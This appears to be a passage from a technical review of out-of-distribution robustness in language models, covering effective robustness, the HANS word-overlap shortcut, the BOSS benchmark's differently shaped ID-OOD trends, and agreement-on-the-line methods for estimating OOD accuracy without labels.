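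The robustness gains in sentiment analysis were also uneven. BERT Large was more robust than BERT Base only above about 92% accuracy on IMDb. The researchers suspect that training was unstable below that level, where BERT Large had seen fewer than 1,000 examples. From IMDb to Amazon reviews, the medium-sized model already had almost equal ID and OOD accuracy, which left larger models little room to improve. BERT Large was less robust there than some smaller models.

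### Varying the amount of pretraining text

Most base models differ in size, pretraining text and training method at once. To isolate the amount of text, Liu and colleagues (2023) used RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They describe the data as web text, but according to *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020), it was a mixture of Wikipedia articles and self-published books from the site Smashwords. Pretraining on more of this text raised sample efficiency in all three tasks.

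In sentiment models trained on IMDb, robustness improved mostly between 100 million and 1 billion words of pretraining data. The average for question answering combines opposite results. With SQuAD as the in-distribution data, more pretraining raised robustness on BioASQ's medical questions, but on NaturalQuestions the model pretrained on 10 million words was more robust than the other two.

More text could help by making a model less likely to rely on artifacts. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had pretrained these RoBERTa models to study this possibility in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They fine-tuned the models on sentences where a grammatical feature and a superficial one always occurred together. In one task, every positive example had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a". They then tested the models on sentences with only one of the two features to see which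 one the models had learned to use.

Models with little pretraining could learn many of the grammatical features when nothing else predicted the label, but they tended to use the superficial ones when both kinds did. The publicly released RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, was the only model to favor grammatical features with some regularity. All the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment were pretrained on at most a thirtieth as much text, so more pretraining text might have made a difference in question answering too.

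Much more pretraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on general benchmarks, even though the base model had kept improving. In smaller models, the same amount of random noise in the weights did more damage after longer pretraining. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. The general benchmarks are different tasks, and the comparison isn't at equal ID scores, so it doesn't measure effective robustness. But it does mean we can't assume that the benefits of going from 10 million to 1 billion words continue at the amounts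 developers use today.

### From single sentences to whole reviews

Among BERT models trained on SST-2, larger ones needed fewer examples but had lower effective robustness on IMDb. Both datasets consist of opinions about films, but SST-2's examples are single sentences averaging 20 tokens, while IMDb's are entire reviews averaging 272.5. The first few sentences of a review often just summarise the plot, so a model can't judge the review from its opening alone.

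Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to this difference in length. A larger BERT is better at classifying sentences, which raises its SST-2 score, but it is no better at handling inputs far longer than those it trained on. For example, suppose that a small and a large model both score 85 on IMDb, and that they score 88 and 92 on SST-2. If the trend predicts IMDb scores of 84 and 88 for them, the small model has an effective robustness of +1 and the large one −3. (The 2023 paper describes the larger models' IMDb accuracy as lower in one sentence and as unchanged in another. Effective robustness falls either way.)

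Two other results fit this explanation. When models were trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2 instead, larger models were more robust. Pretraining on more text made models more sample-efficient on SST-2 but hardly changed their robustness on IMDb, as expected if they lacked training on long reviews. High sample efficiency may even contribute to the problem, because at equal SST-2 accuracy the larger model has trained on fewer sentences, and so probably on fewer long ones.

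The hypothesis depends on artifacts being the main reason accuracy drops OOD. Here the drop seems to come from models lacking a skill that they don't learn from the ID data, and training on fewer ID examples can't give them that skill.

### HANS and the word-overlap artifact

In MultiNLI and SNLI, when two sentences share most of their words, the first usually entails the second. HANS, introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), tests directly whether a model relies on this artifact. In every HANS pair, all the words of the second sentence occur in the first, but entailment holds in only half of the pairs, so a model that relies entirely on overlap scores 50%. For instance, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors".

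*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) explains that the examples come from 30 templates. Ten cover general word overlap, ten cover cases where the second sentence is a continuous stretch of the first, and ten cover cases where that stretch is also a grammatical unit, such as a subordinate clause.

In the appendix of the 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues plot HANS accuracy for all three interventions. The HANS axes run from 50% to about 70% for models trained on MultiNLI, and to about 62% for those trained on SNLI. Accuracy on the training task reaches about 85% for MultiNLI and 90% for SNLI. Neither larger BERT models nor up to a billion words of pretraining came close to eliminating the reliance on word overlap. HANS scores this close to 50% make it hard to compare robustness, because two models that both rely on overlap score about the same however much their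 in-distribution accuracy differs.

*Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) gives the best support for the hypothesis. With zero-shot prompting, RoBERTa-large scored 51.1% on MultiNLI and 62.6% on HANS. Chance accuracy is about 33% on MultiNLI, which has three labels, and 50% on HANS, which has two. After prompt fine-tuning on 512 examples per label, MultiNLI accuracy rose to 84.3%, but HANS accuracy fell to 54.8%, a drop in absolute terms and not just relative to a trend. On pairs with general word overlap but no entailment, accuracy dropped below 10%.

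Utama and colleagues reduced this loss by penalising the squared distance between the fine-tuned weights and the pretrained ones. The penalty lowered MultiNLI accuracy by 1.6 points, to 82.7%, and raised HANS accuracy by 5.4 points, to 60.2%.

Much more in-distribution data had the opposite effect. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) fine-tuned models on the standard MultiNLI training set and tested them on the word-overlap part of HANS. The table gives each model's median over six runs, after one epoch and after six epochs. The last column is the average of the two HANS columns.

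| Model | Epochs | MultiNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, no entailment | HANS, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT Base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT Large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| BERT Large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa Base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa Base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa Large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
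| RoBERTa Large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

BERT Large after six epochs and RoBERTa Base after one differ by 0.1 points on MultiNLI and by 20.7 on HANS, so ID accuracy barely predicts HANS accuracy here. Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap by the difference between the two HANS columns. By that measure BERT Base looks much better after six epochs, but the average of the two columns rose by only 2.3 points. The model no longer follows the overlap shortcut consistently, but it has hardly learned to do the task without it.

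Both studies tested RoBERTa Large. Its accuracy on overlapping pairs without entailment was below 10% after about 1,500 training examples and 92.4% after six epochs on the full training set. This is probably because fewer than 0.1% of MultiNLI's training pairs contradict the overlap rule. A sample of 1,500 would include one or two of them at most, while the full set of roughly 390,000 could include a few hundred. A model can learn the shortcut from a few examples but needs far more to learn the exceptions. The two studies also used different output layers, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

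Better-pretrained models seem to learn more from such exceptions. When Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1% to 1% of the training sentences with ones that separated the two features, models with more pretraining generally needed fewer such sentences to adopt the grammatical feature. Bandel and colleagues think larger models gain a similar advantage from pretraining. Larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa were 4% to 8% better than smaller ones at predicting probable sentences but 15% to 33% better on improbable ones.

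On HANS, seeing less in-distribution data preserves robustness only as long as the model sees too little to learn the exceptions to a shortcut. High sample efficiency can mean that a model learns the shortcut quickly or that it learns the exceptions quickly.

### The disagreement about zero-shot prompting

Zero-shot prompting uses no in-distribution examples, so under the hypothesis it should be the most robust method. Liu and colleagues tested this with BERT Base and text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3, on natural language inference and sentiment analysis. On average, the zero-shot models lay on or below the trend for prompt fine-tuning, whereas in question answering they lay well above the baseline.

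These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies use different reference lines. Awadalla and colleagues compared zero-shot models with fully fine-tuned ones, and also found few-shot prompt fine-tuning above that baseline. A zero-shot model could lie on the prompt fine-tuning trend and still be more robust than standard fine-tuning predicts. Awadalla and colleagues wrote that both studies found no additional robustness in few-shot fine-tuned models. This is true for their span-prediction models, but both studies report a gain for prompt fine-tuning when examples are few.

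The results still conflict for models tested on SNLI with MultiNLI as the in-distribution data. Zero-shot models, prompt fine-tuned models and standard fine-tuned models all followed the same trend there, so the zero-shot models had no advantage in effective robustness.

The task may explain this. In question answering, extra words in the answers may inflate a zero-shot model's effective robustness, but a natural language inference model only chooses among a few labels. MultiNLI and SNLI also use the same three labels, so a model that misunderstands "neutral" will lose accuracy on both.

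The studies also used different models. Liu and colleagues' BERT Base is far smaller than the best zero-shot models in the question-answering study, and they compare a single GPT-3 result with a curve from BERT, which was pretrained differently. In experiments by Utama and colleagues, RoBERTa-large had a zero-shot advantage on HANS, so the lack of one on SNLI doesn't hold for all inference tests. Perhaps MultiNLI and SNLI share many artifacts, so a fine-tuned model can keep using them.

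Newer studies also have trouble choosing datasets that are clearly different. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, the near-equal OOD results for invented languages did not carry over to natural-language datasets. The paper suggests two reasons: the base model may have seen the test data in pretraining, and the supposedly OOD tasks may not be distinct enough from the ID ones.

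## Five language tasks where the trend is straight, bent or reversed

Measuring effective robustness requires the reference models to follow a stable trend. They do on SquadShifts, but those test sets differ from SQuAD only in their text. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that the OOD sets in most earlier studies were too similar to the training data or too easy. They built BOSS, a benchmark of harder and less similar test sets, and found that the shape of the relation between ID and OOD scores varies by task.

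### How BOSS selects its datasets

BOSS has five tasks, each with one ID dataset and three OOD datasets. The two tasks not yet described are toxicity detection, in which a model decides whether a comment is abusive, and named entity recognition, in which it marks the names of people, organisations, places and other things in a text. The table gives the scores of conventionally fine-tuned models, with a DeBERTa used for named entity recognition and T5 models for the other tasks. Scores are F1 for named entity recognition and question answering, and accuracy for the rest.

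| Task | ID dataset | OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Amazon reviews (90.9) | DynaSent (47.4), SemEval (49.9), SST (75.2) |
| Toxicity detection | Civil Comments (87.2) | AdvCivil (57.5), Implicit Hate (63.8), ToxiGen (68.8) |
| Natural language inference | MultiNLI (89.4) | ANLI (36.2), ContractNLI (37.1), WANLI (63.3) |
| Named entity recognition | Few-NERD (79.9) | CoNLL (69.1), E-NER (48.0), WNUT (45.5) |
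| Question answering | SQuAD (93.1) | AdversarialQA (51.2), NewsQA (63.8), SearchQA (37.5) |

The ID dataset must be large and varied, so a model can learn the task from it. The OOD datasets must come from different sources, differ in meaning from the ID data and from each other, and cause a large drop in score. Yuan and colleagues measured similarity in meaning with SimCSE, a model that represents texts as vectors.

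For toxicity detection, the researchers started with eight candidate datasets. They chose Civil Comments as the in-distribution (ID) dataset because it was by far the largest and covered six kinds of toxicity. They removed two datasets that were too similar to it, with SimCSE scores of 76 and 80 out of 100. HSOL and Implicit Hate both consisted of tweets, so they kept only one. Although HSOL was less similar to Civil Comments (51, against 69 for Implicit Hate), they kept Implicit Hate because a fine-tuned model scored lower on it (63.8, against 76.0 on HSOL). They also dropped a dataset of forum posts because the model still scored 80.4 on it.

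When the criteria conflicted, difficulty therefore counted for more than dissimilarity. But a dataset can also be difficult because its makers understood the labels differently. In the Amazon data, the middle label means a three-star review, which often mixes praise and complaints, whereas a neutral tweet in another dataset may express no opinion. A model can score much lower on such a dataset without misunderstanding the text.

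Several of the sets are also not natural distribution shifts. AdvCivil consists of Civil Comments examples that an attack program altered by inserting typos and distracting sentences. Three annotators then removed examples whose meaning had changed. The examples in AdversarialQA and ANLI are new, but people wrote them to fool existing models.

### Three shapes

To get models with a wide range of ID scores, Yuan and colleagues varied model size and the number of training steps, training examples, and trained weights. In the image studies, changes like these had moved models along a single line.

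In language, out-of-distribution (OOD) scores rise in a straight line with in-distribution (ID) scores only for some tasks. This pattern holds from Few-NERD to WNUT, a set of social media posts with new and unusual names. It also holds for the other named entity and sentiment datasets and most of the toxicity datasets. The slope on these datasets is below 1, so the drop from ID to OOD grows as models improve. On every SquadShifts set except the new Wikipedia questions, the slope on raw F1 is above 1, so the drop shrinks as models improve.

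The trend from SQuAD to AdversarialQA bends. AdversarialQA scores rise slowly up to a turning point, after which a small gain on SQuAD comes with a large gain on AdversarialQA. Yuan and colleagues see this shape in question answering generally, and Awadalla and colleagues had earlier found a similar bend on DROP. The proposed explanation is that models first learn patterns that work only in SQuAD and become more generally skilled at the task later in training.

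However, part of the bend may come from the scale. Yuan and colleagues fitted their lines to ordinary scores, and a trend that is straight on the logit scale curves upward when plotted with ordinary scores. For example, the two-point line for SQuAD and Amazon reviews predicts Amazon scores of 30, 48 and 76 for SQuAD scores of 50, 70 and 90, so the predicted Amazon score rises by 18 points over the first 20-point gain on SQuAD and by 28 over the second. The scale can't explain all the bending, since the bend on DROP appeared on logit axes.

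The trend from MultiNLI to ANLI is V-shaped, with ANLI accuracy first falling and then rising as MultiNLI accuracy increases. Yuan and colleagues compare this with the finding that some large language models get worse at a task as they grow and then get better again. The usual explanation is that the data contains a "distractor task", an easier task that gives the right answer in many cases. In natural language inference, this could be detecting whether the two sentences share words. Mediocre models do worse on ANLI as they get better at the distractor task, which strong models learn to ignore.

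This explanation is consistent with the results on HANS, where models learned the word-overlap shortcut long before they learned its exceptions. How ANLI was collected suggests another reason. If the dataset kept examples that models of the time got wrong, similar models will do especially badly on it, and accuracy will recover only with clearly better models. Yuan and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

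The scores of individual models show the steep right arm of the V. A T5 with 3 billion parameters scored 90.6 on MultiNLI, only 1.2 points more than the smaller T5 in the table. On ANLI it scored 46.0, while the smaller model scored 36.2, barely better than the roughly 33% expected from guessing.

### Fitting one line to a bent or V-shaped trend

If a researcher fits a straight line to a bent trend, models can seem robust or fragile just because of where they are along the bend. The table shows this for four hypothetical models in each case, with ordinary scores and a least-squares line. All the models lie exactly on the bent or V-shaped trend, so their effective robustness should be zero.

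| ID score | Bent: OOD score | Line predicts | Apparent robustness | V-shaped: OOD score | Line predicts | Apparent robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 17.0 | +3.0 | 36 | 33.6 | +2.4 |
| 60 | 25 | 27.4 | −2.4 | 32 | 33.9 | −1.9 |
| 80 | 30 | 37.7 | −7.7 | 28 | 34.2 | −6.2 |
| 90 | 50 | 42.9 | +7.1 | 40 | 34.3 | +5.7 |

In both cases the best model looks robust and the model at the turning point looks fragile. In the V-shaped case, the line is also almost flat, which would suggest that in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores are unrelated.

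As on DROP, fitting the line only to strong models makes weaker ones, such as zero-shot models, look robust. In the bent case, a line through the two best models has a slope of 2 and predicts an OOD score of −10 for a model with an ID score of 60. The model scores 25, so its effective robustness appears to be 35 points. In the V-shaped case, the same mistake gives 28 points. On the logit scale, predicted scores can't fall below zero, but the fit still overstates the weaker models' robustness.

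Comparing models at equal ID scores, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids the problem, but it requires fine-tuned models with ID scores as low as those of the prompted models. A researcher can also fit a curve with a turning point, but this requires enough models on both sides of that point.

### Weak correlation on paraphrases

For some datasets there is hardly any trend to fit. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the GLUE benchmark with 15 OOD datasets for eight of its tasks and tested 21 pretrained models. ELECTRA-large had the highest average on both, with 89.2 on GLUE and 74.6 on the OOD sets. People who had seen instructions and a few ID examples scored 81.3 on the OOD sets.

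In-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores were linearly related in most of the tasks, including textual similarity and a task built from SQuAD's questions. But the correlation was extremely weak for models trained on either of GLUE's two paraphrase datasets, MRPC and QQP. MRPC has pairs of sentences from news articles, and QQP has pairs of questions from Quora. The OOD tests for each were the other dataset and a set of tweets.

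Perhaps the makers of these datasets had different ideas of how close in meaning two sentences must be. The choice of models could also contribute, because fully fine-tuned models of similar quality have similar ID scores, and scores that hardly vary can't explain much of the variation in OOD scores. A broader sample with undertrained and few-shot models might have shown a clearer trend. Either way, predictions from ID scores on these two datasets are too imprecise to support a claim that a model is effectively robust.

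Yang and colleagues rank models by the percentage of their ID score that they lose out of distribution. ELECTRA-large ranks first, with a loss of 16.3%. Like all raw drops, this measure favours strong models, and ELECTRA-large also scores highest on the ID data.

### When better ID scores go with worse OOD scores

The trend is reversed on AdvCivil, a version of Civil Comments altered by an attack program. The models in BOSS form two separate lines, and on both, higher accuracy on Civil Comments goes with lower accuracy on AdvCivil. Yuan and colleagues think models gain in-distribution accuracy partly by relying on dataset artifacts, which the attack program removes.

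The scores of two prompted models suggest a simpler cause. T0, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, scored 10.6 on Civil Comments and 80.9 on AdvCivil, while LLaMA with 7 billion parameters scored 89.7 and 20.2. The two models' scores on each dataset add up to about 100, which would happen if T0 labeled almost every comment toxic, LLaMA labeled almost none toxic, and about a tenth of Civil Comments but four fifths of AdvCivil were toxic. If so, any change that makes a model more likely to label comments toxic will lower its ID score and raise its OOD score, whether or not the model relies on artifacts.

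This matters for judging methods that are supposed to improve robustness. FreeLB, which trains on perturbed word embeddings, was the most successful of five such methods on BOSS, where it beat ordinary fine-tuning on nine of the 15 OOD sets. Its largest gain was on AdvCivil, from 57.5 to 63.6, while its accuracy on Civil Comments fell from 87.2 to 85.6. AdvCivil accuracy tends to rise as Civil Comments accuracy falls, so at least part of the gain isn't effective robustness. On the other 14 OOD sets, the average gain was about half a point. The other four methods (random edits to the training text, two modified loss functions and an ensemble) helped on some datasets and hurt on others. In the question-answering study, FreeLB made no noticeable difference.

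Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that falling trends are more common than published studies suggest, because researchers tend to choose models to test in a way that hides them. Their main example is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images on which earlier work had found no clear trend. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. For each network, they retrained the last layer with ten further seeds for one to ten epochs, producing 1,000 classifiers.

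In almost all ten groups, training for more epochs raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The decline was much clearer with the addition of classifiers trained to rely on different features from one another, which cover a wider range of scores. But it disappeared in a plot of all ten groups together that included only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs. Those points formed a vertical strip, with nearly equal ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy. Most studies of language models also include just one finished checkpoint per model, so they could miss this kind of decline.

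Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations on four of five other datasets, one of which consists of text. The task is to assign abstracts of scientific preprints to one of 172 categories, and the OOD abstracts come from a different period. They fine-tuned BERT-tiny with several training methods and ten seeds each, and measured accuracy after every epoch. The epochs with the best ID accuracy generally differed from those with the best OOD accuracy, so a developer who chooses a checkpoint by ID accuracy would usually miss the best one for newer or older abstracts. They also found that OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose in published results on three inference benchmarks, while the two tended to rise together in question-answering results from the same publication.

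### A condition for a falling trend

Teney and colleagues prove that the trend can fall even in linear regression. The target y depends on an invariant feature x in the same way everywhere, and a spurious feature z is a noisy copy of y:

y = γx + ε

z = y + α·n

Here ε has variance s² and n is noise with variance 1. The factor α differs between ID and OOD data. Their theorem covers any number of features and shows that adding a spurious feature lowers the ID loss and raises the OOD loss if α changes enough.

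With one feature of each kind, we can calculate how much is enough. A model that uses only x has an expected squared error of s² on both kinds of data. If the model may also use z, the best weight for it on ID data is k = s²/(s² + α_ID²), and the prediction becomes γx + k(z − γx). The errors are then

ID loss = s²·α_ID²/(s² + α_ID²)

OOD loss = (1 − k)²·s² + k²·α_OOD²

The ID loss is always below s², so training will always favour the use of z. The OOD loss is above s² exactly when

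α_OOD² > s² + 2α_ID²

For example, let s² and α_ID² both be 1. Using z lowers the ID loss from 1 to 0.5. If α_OOD² is 2, the OOD loss also falls, to 0.75. If α_OOD² is 5, the OOD loss rises to 1.5. The same artifact can therefore make OOD performance rise or fall as ID performance improves, depending on how much less reliable the artifact is in the new data.

Teney and colleagues order the possible trends by the size of the shift. Mild shifts give a rising trend, larger ones give no clear trend, and severe ones give a falling trend. Under the most extreme shifts, all OOD scores are low. They call this ordering informal, and BOSS fits it only partly. The fine-tuned model drops by 44 points from Amazon reviews to DynaSent, where the trend is straight, and by 42 points from SQuAD to AdversarialQA, where it is bent. The size of the drop evidently doesn't determine the shape of the trend, which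 probably depends more on how the shift affects the particular patterns that models rely on.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models on BOSS

Yuan and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with three general-purpose language models: LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. All three date from 2022 or 2023, and far stronger models have since replaced them. Each prompt included a few examples from the ID dataset. Each cell gives the ID score followed by the mean of the three OOD scores.

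| Task | Fine-tuned | LLaMA-7B | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 90.9 / 57.5 | 84.3 / 52.3 | 84.6 / 73.7 | 87.8 / 72.5 |
| Toxicity detection | 87.2 / 63.4 | 89.7 / 47.8 | 78.2 / 68.3 | 60.2 / 70.4 |
| Natural language inference | 89.4 / 45.5 | 39.8 / 30.3 | 71.2 / 53.2 | 68.1 / 49.5 |
| Named entity recognition | 79.9 / 54.2 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 48.6 / 48.5 | 40.2 / 43.7 |
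| Question answering | 93.1 / 50.8 | 67.6 / 41.8 | 82.3 / 60.6 | 82.8 / 55.1 |

(The paper prints two sets of toxicity scores for the fine-tuned model. The other has an ID score of 88.6 and an OOD mean of 59.6.)

They conclude that developers should fine-tune a small model for ID data and use a large model with in-context learning for OOD data. On ID data, the fine-tuned models do better in every comparison except toxicity detection, where LLaMA scores higher. On OOD data, the result depends on which large model is used. Text-davinci-003 beats the fine-tuned models on nine of the 15 datasets, gpt-3.5-turbo on seven, and LLaMA on only two. The fine-tuned model is ahead on all three OOD datasets for named entities.

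In some of these tasks, we can infer effective robustness without a fitted line, though a higher OOD score alone isn't enough. In sentiment analysis, text-davinci-003 has a lower ID score than the fine-tuned model but a higher OOD score. Since the trend rises, it predicts a lower OOD score for text-davinci-003 than for the fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned model lies on the trend, the effective robustness of text-davinci-003 is at least the difference between their OOD scores, about 16 points. Some of this difference may reflect the meaning of the middle label, which the fine-tuned model learned from three-star reviews.

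The same reasoning gives at least 10 points for question answering, where the trend is bent but still rises. Nearly all of that comes from SearchQA, where text-davinci-003 scores 69.6 and the fine-tuned model scores 37.5, though text-davinci-003 may know many of the answers from memory. The fine-tuned model does slightly better on the other two datasets combined.

In natural language inference, a low ID score paired with a high OOD score doesn't show that a model is above the trend, because on the left arm of the V-shaped trend, lower ID scores predict higher OOD scores. Text-davinci-003 is still probably above the trend on ANLI, since its score of 50.9 is higher than that of either fully fine-tuned T5 model. On AdvCivil, where OOD scores fall as ID scores rise, gpt-3.5-turbo scores 80.6. T0 scores about the same, apparently by labeling almost everything toxic, and gpt-3.5-turbo's low score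 of 60.2 on Civil Comments suggests that it has some of the same tendency.

In named entity recognition, the 3-billion-parameter T5, fine-tuned on all the data, had nearly the same ID score on Few-NERD as text-davinci-003 (46.8 and 48.6). Their mean OOD scores were 46.6 for T5 and 48.5 for text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-003 scored 7 to 9 points higher on two of the OOD datasets and 10 points lower on the third, so this comparison gives no sign of a general advantage for prompting.

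All these calculations treat the fine-tuning dataset as in-distribution for every model, even though the models didn't all train on it in the same way. Yuan and colleagues add that the pretraining text may have included some of the OOD datasets.

### More examples in the prompt

In BOSS, including examples from the ID dataset in the prompt usually improved performance on OOD data. Compared with zero-shot prompting, they raised text-davinci-003's mean OOD score in all five tasks, by 2 points in sentiment analysis and toxicity detection and by 10 in named entity recognition. For most tasks, examples from the OOD dataset's own training data helped no more than ID examples, as Si and colleagues had found with GPT-3. In question answering, however, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 56.6 on NewsQA with examples from that dataset and 50.4 with examples from SQuAD, perhaps because the NewsQA examples showed the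 kind of answer required.

*On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports the opposite effect. It tested six families of open models on text classification, with examples in the prompt from a different distribution than the test texts. The shifts involved new domains, adversarial examples and dialects. Accuracy was significantly lower than with prompt examples from the test distribution, and it fell further as more were added.

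The two results may be compatible. BOSS compares prompts that have no examples with prompts that have a few, and the first few mainly show the model the labels and the form of the answer, which is especially useful in named entity recognition. Further examples provide less information about the task and more about their source. If they also raise ID accuracy, or at least don't lower it, then effective robustness falls by at least as much as OOD accuracy. This resembles the effect of few-shot fine-tuning on the GPT models, except that the weights don't change. Such a drop would be evidence against the idea that in-context learning is robust because models learn almost nothing specific from the examples.

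The workshop paper's remedy was to replace the examples in the prompt with a description of the target texts. This raised zero-shot accuracy to the level that models reach with examples from the target distribution. Developers can use this method only if they know in advance what kind of text to expect.

*Toward Robust In-Context Learning* (Xu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where the developer has no access to the target data. It builds on the finding that large language models do well on OOD tasks but lose their advantage as the shift becomes more severe. The method keeps the examples but selects them more carefully from the source data, using other OOD data as a stand-in for the unknown target.

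More examples can also help when the shift is between the tasks in pretraining and those at test time. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), a theoretical study of in-context linear regression, finds that the model needs more examples when the shift is harder, and that models with greater capacity tolerate larger shifts. The examples in its prompts come from the same task as the test question, so they carry information about the new task, whereas those in the workshop paper's experiments carried information about the wrong distribution.

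## Whether the pretraining corpus moves the trend

Base models differ in their pretraining text, or corpus. If some corpora prepare a model better for unfamiliar material, models with different corpora should form separate trends, as some pretrained image models do. Awadalla and colleagues couldn't isolate this effect because their models also differed in design and size. Two later studies seem to contradict each other. One found that language models with different corpora fall on a single trend after fine-tuning, while the other found that the corpus largely determines the trend.

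### Eleven fine-tuned base models on one line

The evidence for a single trend comes from *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024). The researchers fine-tuned eleven base models: four sizes of GPT-2, three of OPT, a small GPT-Neo, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and Alpaca and Vicuna, two Llama models further trained to follow instructions. They trained all the weights of the GPT and OPT models and used LoRA for the three Llama models. For question answering, they fine-tuned the models on SQuAD and tested them on SquadShifts. For natural language inference, they fine-tuned the models on MultiNLI and tested them on SNLI and a second MultiNLI test set with other genres of text.

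On each test set, the models from all families lay on the same line. The researchers had reason to expect several lines, since image models with different pretraining form several. They suspect the language models share a line because their corpora are much more alike than the image collections, but they did not test this.

The guess is plausible, since all the corpora are broad collections of mostly English text. The eleven models also cover only about four distinct corpora, because models in the same family share most or all of their pretraining text, and Alpaca and Vicuna share Llama's.

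### Estimating OOD scores without labels

The study's main purpose was to estimate a model's OOD score without labelled OOD data. The method relies on agreement, which is how often two models give the same answer. For question answering, agreement is the F1 overlap between the two models' answers. Measuring it requires the questions but no reference answers.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues discovered in 2022 that agreement follows the same line as accuracy. Their finding, called agreement-on-the-line, concerned neural networks trained from scratch. If accuracy is linear on the probit scale, then for any models i and j

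probit(OOD accuracy of i) = a · probit(ID accuracy of i) + b

probit(OOD agreement of i and j) = a · probit(ID agreement of i and j) + b

with the same slope a and intercept b in both equations. When accuracies don't follow a line, agreements don't either.

ALine-S, the simpler version of the method, measures how often each pair of models agrees on ID and on OOD texts, fits a line to these points, and uses the line to estimate each model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 85% of ID questions and 70% of OOD questions, and another pair on 90% and 77%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.87 and an intercept of −0.38. For a model with 88% ID accuracy, the line predicts an OOD accuracy of 74%.

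ALine-D also takes account of how each model agrees with the others. Write A for the probit of a model's accuracy and G for the probit of a pair's agreement. Averaging the accuracy equation over models i and j and subtracting the agreement equation removes the intercept:

½ [A_OOD(i) + A_OOD(j)] = G_OOD(i,j) + a · (½ [A_ID(i) + A_ID(j)] − G_ID(i,j))

Every term on the right-hand side can be measured without OOD labels. Each pair of models gives one such equation, and the unknowns are the models' OOD accuracies. Three models give three equations in three unknowns. Larger collections give more equations than unknowns, so the method solves them approximately by least squares.

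ALine-S places every model exactly on the line, so it assigns each an effective robustness of zero. It can therefore estimate the scores of ordinary models but can't identify unusually robust ones.

### Why the output layers must start from different random weights

OOD accuracy is usually lower than ID accuracy, so agreement can only follow the same line if models also agree less on OOD data, which requires them to make different mistakes there. Copies of one base model may make similar mistakes, because light fine-tuning changes them little and they may all revert to the same pretrained behaviour on unfamiliar text. Their agreement then stays high, the fitted line lies too close to the line where ID and OOD values are equal, and the method overestimates OOD accuracy.

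The researchers tested three ways of making the copies differ: new random weights in the output layer, a different order of the training examples, and a different random tenth of the training set. The table gives the average error of ALine-D as a percentage of the true F1 score, first on Amazon reviews and then on Reddit posts.

| Difference between copies | GPT-2 Medium | OPT-125M | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
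| Output layer's starting weights | 6.3 / 3.5 | 6.5 / 5.4 | 14.7 / 8.6 |
| Order of examples | 10.3 / 9.6 | 11.4 / 8.7 | 16.6 / 9.2 |
| Choice of examples | 16.2 / 13.9 | 11.2 / 9.7 | 22.1 / 18.6 |

Random output layers gave the lowest error in every case, although for BERT they were hardly better than changing the order of examples. This fits Kumar and colleagues' account, in which a random output layer distorts the pretrained features. If each random start distorts them differently, the copies will also make different errors on OOD data. Random output layers thus make OOD accuracy easier to estimate, although they may harm robustness.

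When the researchers instead trained GPT-2 to write its answers as text, without a new output layer, agreement between copies followed the accuracy line whichever of the three differences they used. They think the much larger number of possible answers already makes the copies differ enough.

### How accurate the estimates are

With a mixed collection of base models and random output layers, the errors on SquadShifts were small. The table compares the method with three alternatives. ATC counts the answers for which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold set on ID data. DOC-Feat uses the fall in average confidence from ID to OOD data. The third, in the last column, uses agreement itself as the estimated score. All errors are percentages of the true score.

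| Test set | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC | DOC-Feat | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 6.6 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 25.2 |
| New York Times | 1.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| Reddit | 3.5 | 3.6 | 19.1 | 9.2 | 26.6 |
| Amazon | 4.9 | 3.6 | 24.4 | 7.3 | 26.5 |

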